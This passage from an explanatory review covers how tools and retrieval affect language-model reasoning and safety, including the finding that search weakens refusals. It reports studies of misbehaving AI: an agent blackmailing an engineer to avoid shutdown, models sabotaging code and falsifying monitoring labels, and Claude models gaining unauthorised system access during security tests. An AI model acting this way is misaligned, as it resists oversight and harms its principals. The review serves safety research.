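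One such problem is about polygons inscribed in a circle. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and the circle has radius $a+b$. For how many pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, does such a polygon exist? The model set $x = a/(a+b)$ and reduced the geometry to a single equation:

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940 with a solution. It did the geometry itself and used Python for checks it could not practically have done in prose.

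The answer is right, but the argument has a gap. The program only checks for a change of sign between a few fixed values of $x$. If an equation had two solutions between the same two values, the sign would be the same at both values and the program would miss the solutions. The working that Lin and Xu print doesn't rule this out, so it would lose points with a marker who wanted a proof.

### Calculations too long for text

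The clearest case of a tool extending a model comes from a puzzle in Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. A model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term involves three of twelve yes-or-no variables, so there are 220 possible terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 worked examples. It has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution, and find the term that accounts for the rest. The method is the same at every step, but the calculation gets longer as the list of known terms grows.

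| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program improves a model's reasoning even if the program never runs. They let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the program and its output in the context, and then disabled execution for the next step. Both models scored at about chance, even with three opportunities to revise, so the benefit came from running the code.

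The puzzle mostly shows a failure of execution, though the researchers describe it as a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A model that can write a working program for a step evidently knows the method. This failure is close to what Lin and Xu's token argument predicts.

Code can also largely replace reasoning in words on visual tasks, with better results. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters solved 8.6% of a set of image problems when reasoning in text and 32.6% with a plain Python interpreter. It ran code in 99.9% of its attempts. None of the six models tested passed 25% by thinking longer in text.

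### Right answers with steps missing

Replacing words with code is a problem when the task is to justify an answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses the term Tool-Induced Myopia for cases where a model narrows its reasoning to what its tool can compute. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression may try many inputs and report the smallest result without showing that nothing smaller is possible.

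One study collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without Python. For correct answers, it measured the share of the reference solution's steps that the model left out. GPT-5 also compared each model's two solutions to a problem and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors.

| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Steps missing without Python | Steps missing with Python | Judge preferred the Python solution |
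|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 58.6% |

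All seven models left out more steps with Python, though the average rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%. The other results varied by model. GPT-4.1-mini became slightly less accurate with Python. The judge strongly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python and slightly preferred o4-mini's. These two models also gained the most accuracy, which does not fit the idea that models simply give up good reasoning for right answers. A separate model that scores individual steps gave lower scores with Python on average (71.1% against 76.7%), but scored Gemini 2.0 Flash higher.

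Some of the missing steps may come from harder problems. At least three in ten of o4-mini's correct answers with Python were on problems it had got wrong without it, and harder problems probably have more steps to miss. Some steps may also count as missing only because the reference solution follows a different valid route from the model's. However, with Python the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unsupported assumptions and logical leaps, as one would expect if code were replacing argument.

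The gap in reasoning widened as the number of tool calls rose. This could mean that heavy use of Python weakens the reasoning, or that models call Python more often on problems that are hard for them to reason through. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similarly ambiguous result. On its five benchmarks, runs that used more computation on tools and reasoning tended to be wrong more often. The paper also reports that models often reason at length before calling a tool to confirm the result, in which case the tool doesn't replace any of the reasoning.

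Lin and Xu came closer to an experiment on the number of calls by adjusting training to reward early use of Python. The average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and accuracy stayed about the same. They did not measure whether the reasoning behind the answers got worse.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 correct solutions that their measures had marked as the most suspicious, ten from each model, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate across all solutions must be much lower, but a user is unlikely to spot the affected ones. Solutions from weaker models often contained telltale phrases such as "one numerically finds", whereas GPT-5 tended to put the program's output in place of a derivation without comment.

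The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first, a prompt telling the model to treat code only as a source of hints, improved its reasoning but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was preference training on about 600 problems, each with a well-argued solution and a rewritten version that relied on the program's output. Both versions kept the same results, so the model could only learn to prefer the better argument. Accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, below the 48.1% the model left out without Python. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time. The model's score on individual steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, but the results still suggest that much of the problem is a habit that training can change.

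### What a model keeps when the tool is gone

After Bai and colleagues trained their model to reason with code, they removed the interpreter, and the model's scores dropped sharply. This shows that the model depended on the tool, but not necessarily that it had lost skill. It had used Python for calculations throughout training, so it had little practice at finishing them in text.

A model's accuracy without a tool also depends on how the tester removes the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, studied models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. When the prompt described the tool but the models could not run it, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for one model and 13.0 points lower for another than when the prompt did not mention the tool.

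In the main experiment, training with a tool did not reduce performance without it. Two models were trained by RL with the zoom tool and tested repeatedly with and without it. Over 70% of the change in performance also appeared when the tool was absent. Most of the learning had little to do with zooming, since models given the same training without the tool did about as well. They reached 64.4% and 67.8%, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% for the zoom-trained models when tested without the tool.

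Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, looked for skills that come specifically from the tool. They took questions that a model gets wrong alone but right with visual tools, such as a text reader or a chart parser. They then measured the share of these questions that a model trained with tools could answer without them, but a model trained without tools could not. This share peaked at about 19% and fell to 14% by the end of training.

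That figure covers only questions whose evidence survives in the version of the image that the model processes. When shrinking the image had destroyed the relevant detail, the share stayed at about 2%, which the researchers regard as noise. With a higher image resolution, the models learned to answer these questions almost as readily as the others. So a model can learn to do a tool's computation itself, but it cannot learn to recover information that is missing from its input. A search engine mostly supplies such missing information, so practice with search would not free a model from needing search.

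Withdrawing the tools gradually preserves much more of the skill. In Cui and colleagues' method, the software at first runs every tool call, then runs fewer and fewer. When it withholds a result, the model has to predict the tool's output and gets extra reward if the prediction resembles the real output. By the end of training, the model could answer 42% of those questions without tools, compared with 27% when the tools were cut off abruptly and 13% when the model was penalized for each call. A developer who wants a model to work without a tool therefore has to teach it the skill directly, because discouraging calls is not enough.

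Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, had similar success by rewriting tool runs as prose. On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on its own and 47.2% with tools that locate objects and estimate depth and orientation. The researchers trained it to use the tools, then rewrote its successful runs as chains of reasoning and trained it on those too. It then scored 84.6% with the tools and 73.8% without them. Some of this gain may come from practice on similar questions, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematics, so that a smaller model can learn from a program's steps and then work without the program.

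### Proofs with and without tools

The strongest evidence that models can reason without tools comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said its model used neither tools nor the internet. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry had relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and had scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, so by 2025 improvements in the models had made up for the loss of the checker.

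Olympiad problems favour this way of working because their setters design them for teenagers with pen and paper, who can't check ten million cases. Research problems may require checks on that scale. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that models can combine what they have learned in new ways. But the finished proof is weak evidence on whether the model needed tools, because it does not show how much of the search was done in text and how much in code.

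A proof checker also affects reasoning differently from a Python interpreter. Lin and Xu point out that a checker lets a model abandon a wrong line of argument after using only a few tokens. It also guards against the mistake in Tool-Induced Myopia of treating examples as a proof. A Python program can return the smallest of the values it tried, and a model may mistake that value for the true minimum. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a general statement only if every step of the proof follows. The model still has to find the idea for the proof, and someone has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

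### Tasks that gain from a tool and tasks that do not

The evidence that tools extend what a model can do is very strong for long, exact calculations. Even the best models fail at these when they work in text, while a short program succeeds almost every time. The tool replaces some written reasoning, but the model could not have completed that reasoning itself.

On competition problems with a numerical answer, the gain depends on the subject. Bai and colleagues found large improvements from code in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, even after training. Solving a geometry problem usually depends on setting up the right figure, and a program that starts from the wrong one can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. In 36% of the wrong answers they examined, all of the model's code had run successfully.

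For proofs and explanations, a Python interpreter replaces some reasoning. The average effect in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' tests was small, and preference training reversed part of it. A user who needs only the number may not mind a missing step, but a student, referee or engineer who must rely on the argument should ask for the derivation as well as the program's output.

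## How safety training holds up when a model reads retrieved text

A search tool can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Developers teach refusals mostly through conversations that contain little besides a short request. A search agent gets the same request along with several web pages and an instruction to answer from them, and this input may be too unlike the training examples for the refusal to carry over. The instruction also turns a request for help with a fraud into a request to summarise five articles about fraud, and models have been trained extensively to summarise. If the developer then rewards the agent only for correct answers, as in Search-R1, nothing in the reward preserves the refusals.

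One could also expect retrieval to make a model safer, because a model that keeps to a well-chosen collection such as Wikipedia should draw less on any dangerous material in its weights.

### Refusals with and without a search tool

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. Each model answered alone, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the web. The agents decided whether to search. The researchers also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, whose weights other developers had edited to suppress refusals.

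The harmful requests came from XSTest (200 unsafe prompts) and SafeArena (250 harmful tasks for web agents, such as spreading misinformation). Two other sets, BBQ and AIR-Bench, tested for social bias. A 7-billion-parameter grading model judged whether each answer was a refusal and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 was the safest or least biased. It agreed well with human graders on small samples. The table gives averages over the five models, using one of the two web agents.

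| Test | Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Refusals | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| XSTest | Safety score | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 4.68 |
| SafeArena | Refusals | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |
| SafeArena | Safety score | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 | 4.15 |
| BBQ | Refusals | 90% | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| BBQ | Bias score | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
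| AIR-Bench | Refusals | 75% | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| AIR-Bench | Bias score | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Refusals fell by 17 to 28 percentage points on every test. Safety scores fell less, especially on XSTest, so many of the answers that replaced refusals must have been fairly harmless. On 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to Llama's safety score.

The bias results are harder to interpret. BBQ normally describes a scenario, but the researchers shortened its questions to suit a search engine, for example to "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent can answer that with employment statistics, and the grader may count the answer as a stereotype. One of the paper's examples of bias is an answer about domestic violence that the researchers call statistically supported. The two tests of harmful requests are therefore better evidence that safety declined.

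Yu and colleagues also write that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. This is true of several bias scores, but in the main comparison on harmful requests, only Mistral's web agents scored below the uncensored version, and the difference was well within the margin of error. A separate Llama agent, which searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords, scored about the same as its uncensored version on SafeArena (3.54 against 3.61). The agent refused 36% of the requests, compared with 82% for Llama alone.

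### Larger models, better searches and safety prompts

The researchers repeated the Wikipedia comparison with Gemma models of four sizes. The last column is the average drop in refusals over all four tests.

| Parameters | SafeArena refusals, alone | SafeArena refusals, with Wikipedia | XSTest refusals, alone | XSTest refusals, with Wikipedia | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 82% | 24% | 99% | 68% | 46.5 points |
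| 4 billion | 90% | 59% | 99% | 78% | 30.8 points |
| 12 billion | 92% | 57% | 99% | 87% | 27.5 points |
| 27 billion | 91% | 70% | 100% | 94% | 16.8 points |

Yu and colleagues correctly conclude that the problem persists at every size, but it also shrank by nearly two-thirds. Results for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters are probably a poor guide to how much a far larger model would change.

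With Llama 3.2, a single document from a single search was enough to lower refusals, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds lowered them only slightly further. More accurate retrieval did not solve the problem. Better queries raised the share of relevant documents found on a fact-checking test from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent with better queries was often slightly safer than the one with poor queries, but still less safe than the model alone.

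A safety prompt helped somewhat. It told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query, and to check its answer afterwards. On average, this recovered between a quarter and a half of the refusals that web search had cost. The effect was uneven: on SafeArena, Gemma's refusals rose from 61% to 79%, while Mistral's went from 57% to 55%. (How well rules supplied as text can replace trained ones is a question for the next section.)

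### Harmful answers from harmless documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) checked whether the search brings back dangerous pages, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. A keyword search supplied five Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and each model was prompted to use only those. A safety classifier judged the answers. A document counted as harmful only if both that classifier and a second model judged it harmful.

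Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieved documents and 9.2% with them. The table separates the cases by whether the documents were harmful.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, harmless documents | Unsafe answers, at least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
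| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but such documents were rare. For 94.7% of the questions, all five documents were harmless, and Llama 3 8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers to these questions. Some "harmless" documents may still have contained part of an answer, because the researchers called a document harmful only when both judges agreed.

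An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when one used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own weights, which retrieval had made easier to extract, although the prompt told it to use only the documents.

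Gemma 7B seems to have avoided the problem mainly because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. A model that often fails to find answers in retrieved text will look safer than it is.

### Ability, length and topic

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the search engine and chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench* to separate the possible causes. They asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 346 harmful questions, each answerable at least partly from a particular Wikipedia article. Each model answered with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with articles on unrelated subjects such as birds. The table gives the share of responses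 that contained the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Having the answer in the context made by far the largest difference. Part of this difference comes from greater ability, since a model without documents may give a harmless response only because it does not know the harmful one. But a model that reliably refused such questions would refuse them even with the answer in its context.

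The models that did best on harmless questions with documents tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70, though over only five models). Together with the case of Gemma 7B, this suggests that a model needs some reading skill to misuse a document, but more skill does not necessarily make it less safe.

The unrelated articles were included to test whether extra text alone is enough to weaken refusals. All five models were at their safest with these articles, so longer context alone does not seem to be the cause. However, the prompt told models to answer only from the documents, and many responses said only that the information was not there. Those responses reflected missing information rather than a refusal to help, so the instruction may have hidden some effect of length. The unrelated articles were also too short to provide much evidence about contexts of hundreds of pages.

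With articles on the same topic, separate ratings of how harmful each response was stayed near or below the no-document level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi-4, and rose clearly for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 refused one question outright when it had no documents, but when given articles on the topic, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then gave one from memory.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a stronger effect of topic. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A grader scored responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

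| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| A relevant page arguing against the behaviour, fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, placed in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |

Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the score. The harmful details in these responses were often missing from the page, and masking topic-specific words restored refusals. The researchers conclude that a relevant page activates related knowledge in the weights. Placing the page text in the prompt accounted for 0.67 of the 0.86-point increase, and the tool call added the rest.

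The two studies' findings about topic may differ because their questions differ. A page on the right topic can elicit only information that the model's weights already contain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for details from particular Wikipedia articles, which a small model may never have stored. Nawal and colleagues used broader requests, which a model is more likely to be able to answer from its weights.

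### Does the task change the answer?

Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may lead a model to treat its job as summarising information instead of judging a request, or that instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. They did not test either idea separately. An and colleagues told models either to use only the documents or to use their own knowledge as well. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same with both instructions, so the difference in wording probably does not explain the unsafe answers.

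More direct evidence comes from *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models harmful texts along with ordinary tasks such as translating, summarising or explaining them. A moderation tool flagged 36% of GPT-5.2's responses as harmful and 39% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 4% for the much older Llama 3 8B. Averaged across the models, the tool flagged 51% of translations but only 7% of new texts written on the same topic. Explicitly asking for a safety check before the task substantially reduced the harmful responses.

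These results support the idea that an innocent task can keep a refusal from starting. However, a faithful translation of a violent text will be violent too, and someone might need one for legitimate reasons, such as moderating a forum. Chu and colleagues also supplied the harmful text, so their figures do not measure how often a model would reveal harmful information of its own.

A cleaner experiment would keep the request and the documents fixed and change only whether the model has to summarise. Nawal and colleagues came close by changing when the model fetched a page. If it fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, the average harm score was 2.44 instead of 2.66. They attribute the difference to commitment, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on. This effect explains only a small part of the rise from 1.80.

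The experiments therefore separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of extra text fairly well, and partly separate the model's ability from its willingness. They do not isolate the effect of changing the task, or show how much of the problem arises because safety training lacked examples with documents.

Evidence on stronger models is limited. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, pages arguing against the behaviour raised the score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. None of these studies compared the strongest models of late 2026 with and without retrieval.

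### What training for search does to safety

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha et al., 2025) found that RL for search can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) measured how often models gave harmful answers before and after such training, then tried a reward that covers both safety and usefulness. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of harmful requests, along with accuracy on HotpotQA. The WildTeaming requests are written to get past refusals.

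| System | Harmful, Red-Teaming Resistance | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 19.7% |
| Fixed search step | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 28.1% |
| Agent trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent trained for safety and correct answers | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 39.8% |

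The fixed search step did worst or tied for worst on every set of harmful requests, probably because it adds documents to every request. Training only for correct answers with the RL algorithm PPO made the agent more harmful. With GRPO, the same reward left the agent less harmful than before training, at 23.0%, 20.0% and 78.8%, so search training does not always weaken refusals. Search made little difference to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose rate was 10.5% alone and 11.8% as an agent on the first set, and 8.8% alone and 7.9% as an agent on the second.

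### Rewarding safety and usefulness together

Zhan and colleagues mixed about 79,000 ordinary questions with about 12,000 harmful requests in training. An ordinary question earned a reward for a correct answer. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward for a harmful request was

$$r = 0.5\left(s + 0.01\sum_t 0.9^{\,t-1}v_t\right)$$

where $s$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. For the search query in round $t$, $v_t$ is 1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it is harmful. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3, after one safe query, earns 1.505. A bare refusal with a score of 1 and no search earns 0.5, and an unsafe answer after one harmful query earns about −0.77. The model therefore does best if it offers something useful and safe, such as an explanation of the law.

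Removing either part of the safety reward made the model's answers worse. Without the reward for queries, the share of harmful answers on the Red-Teaming Resistance set rose from 2.2% to 8.9%, even though that reward is tiny compared with the one for the answer. Without the helpfulness score, the model stayed about as safe, but the average helpfulness of its safe answers fell from 2.69 to 1.81.

The combined training also made the agent far safer than the original model without search, so it did more than restore lost refusals. Some of the improvement came from searching less. On the Red-Teaming Resistance set, the agent ran searches on 22% of the requests, compared with 73% after training for correct answers alone. The same model graded the agent's responses in training and in the tests, so the agent may partly have learned to score well with that grader. A 3-billion-parameter model improved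 less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the WildTeaming requests. In all of these tests, the agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains much less dangerous material than the open web.

Filters were less effective. Blocking harmful queries lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's rate of harmful responses on the Red-Teaming Resistance set only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing harmful documents lowered it to 31.7%. Such small drops would be expected if harmless documents can also lead to harmful answers. Nawal and colleagues had more success filtering the finished answer, which left 5.1% of the agents' responses harmful, but this filter also wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless responses.

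Yang and colleagues found a remedy that needs no harmful requests in the RL training data. They identified a direction in the model's internal state that distinguishes harmful search queries from safe ones, and lowered the reward when a query moved towards the harmful side. The trained model's queries became as safe as they had been before search training, with no loss of accuracy and only 0.3% more computation.

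## Whether rules of conduct belong in the weights or in the prompt

A developer can put a rule, like a fact, into a model's context or train it into the weights. For search agents, a safety prompt restored only some of the lost refusals, while safety training restored many more.

A model can read a detailed policy when it needs it, just as it can look up an obscure fact. An online marketplace's rules about which knives people may sell, for example, are partly arbitrary and likely to change, so they suit the prompt better than the weights. Applying rules depends more on what the model learned in training. The model has to recognize that a request might fall under a rule before it can look the rule up. It may notice that it lacks a company's founding year, but it can respond fluently to a harmful request without any sign that it lacks a relevant rule. Even with the rule in the prompt, the model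 may need to use judgment. It can copy a founding year from a database, but to follow a rule against helping people break the law, it has to decide whether answering a particular request would do that. Some users and web pages also try to persuade models to ignore their rules, whereas hardly anyone tries to persuade them that a founding year is wrong.

A developer can write rules of conduct in the prompt, but the model has to learn in training to consult them, apply them sensibly and keep to them under pressure.

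### Training with the policy, then deleting it

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to move a policy from the prompt into the weights. OpenAI used it on its o-series, models that reason in writing before they answer. The training has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), gives the model a safety-related request, and records the reasoning and the answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the examples that remain.
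3. It fine-tunes the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in its context.
4. It continues with RL, using rewards from the same reward model, which still has the policy.

In symbols, the second and third stages amount to

$$(c, y) \sim P_{\text{base}}(c, y \mid s, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the request, $s$ the policy text, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The policy $s$ helps to produce the examples but is missing from the loss. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model has to store much of its content to predict that reasoning well. Loss masking in LMLMs does the reverse.

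In an example from OpenAI, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter-substitution code, asking how a pornographic site can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy rules out instructions for breaking the law, and refuses. Earlier methods used a written policy only to label training examples, so a model had to infer the rule from the labels.

OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) and at answering harmless prompts that look dangerous. OpenAI also reports that o1 generalised well to safety problems unlike those in its training. These results do not isolate the benefit of learning the policy's text, because o1 also reasoned at length before answering and the other three models did not.

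### Reading the policy at run time

A year later, OpenAI released two open models that keep the policy outside the weights. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a policy, and the model reasons about whether a message, an answer or a whole chat breaks it. OpenAI intends the models to work as classifiers alongside an assistant and advises against using them as the assistant itself.

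OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy. If a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would score about 47%.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
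|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% |

Each safeguard model is the gpt-oss model of the same size with extra training in applying policies. That training added 12 to 14 points, while a sixfold increase in size added less than 3. All the models had the policies in the prompt, so the difference comes from how well they had learned to apply them. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, the safeguard models did slightly worse than GPT-5, with F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9 against 81.0.

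OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal model should examine.

The safeguard models did not get better at following instructions in general. When a developer's message told the larger one not to output a certain phrase, it resisted users' attempts to elicit the phrase 79% of the time, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-120b. It protected passwords about as well as gpt-oss-120b did. OpenAI does not know why the safeguard models did worse on several such tests. Skill at applying a policy to someone else's text evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow its own instructions.

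*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that adding rules to an ordinary assistant's prompt mainly changes how readily the model refuses, and does less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A prompt that raised refusal rates by 10 percentage points for both kinds of request would look like an improvement if the test contained only harmful requests.

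### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Anthropic tries to train its models to act on the principles in Claude's constitution without having the text in context. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this. The tests used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal unethically. In one, the agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

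Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests. When it was trained, nearly all of Anthropic's safety examples were chats without tools, and the researchers think this is largely why. Their explanation is consistent with the loss of refusals in search agents.

| Further training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
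| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The examples behind the 15% figure all showed good behaviour, but many did not discuss the ethical question. To get answers that did, the researchers used system prompts telling the model, for instance, that it was deeply opposed to deception and left final decisions to humans. They deleted those instructions before training, much as OpenAI deletes its policy.

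The advice examples worked with far less text, even though they looked much less like the tests. In each example, a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice in a chat. Claude produced the examples by writing scenarios based on sections of the constitution, drafting answers, and then rewriting each answer with the relevant section in its context. Without the rewriting step, the trained model still made unethical choices 19% of the time. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, so the improvement extended beyond the three test scenarios.

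Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on pretraining-style documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of experiments, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chats mostly teach them how to use what they have already learned.

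However, knowing the constitution is not quite the same as adopting it. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

The gains persisted through further RL, but the RL tasks also taught harmlessness, so the experiment does not show whether they would survive long training on something like programming. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped slightly, although the model never needed the tools.

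Later evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training data generalised badly. Their better methods had passed only a few tests, on models that are now old. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

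Real incidents followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

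### Learning whose instructions count

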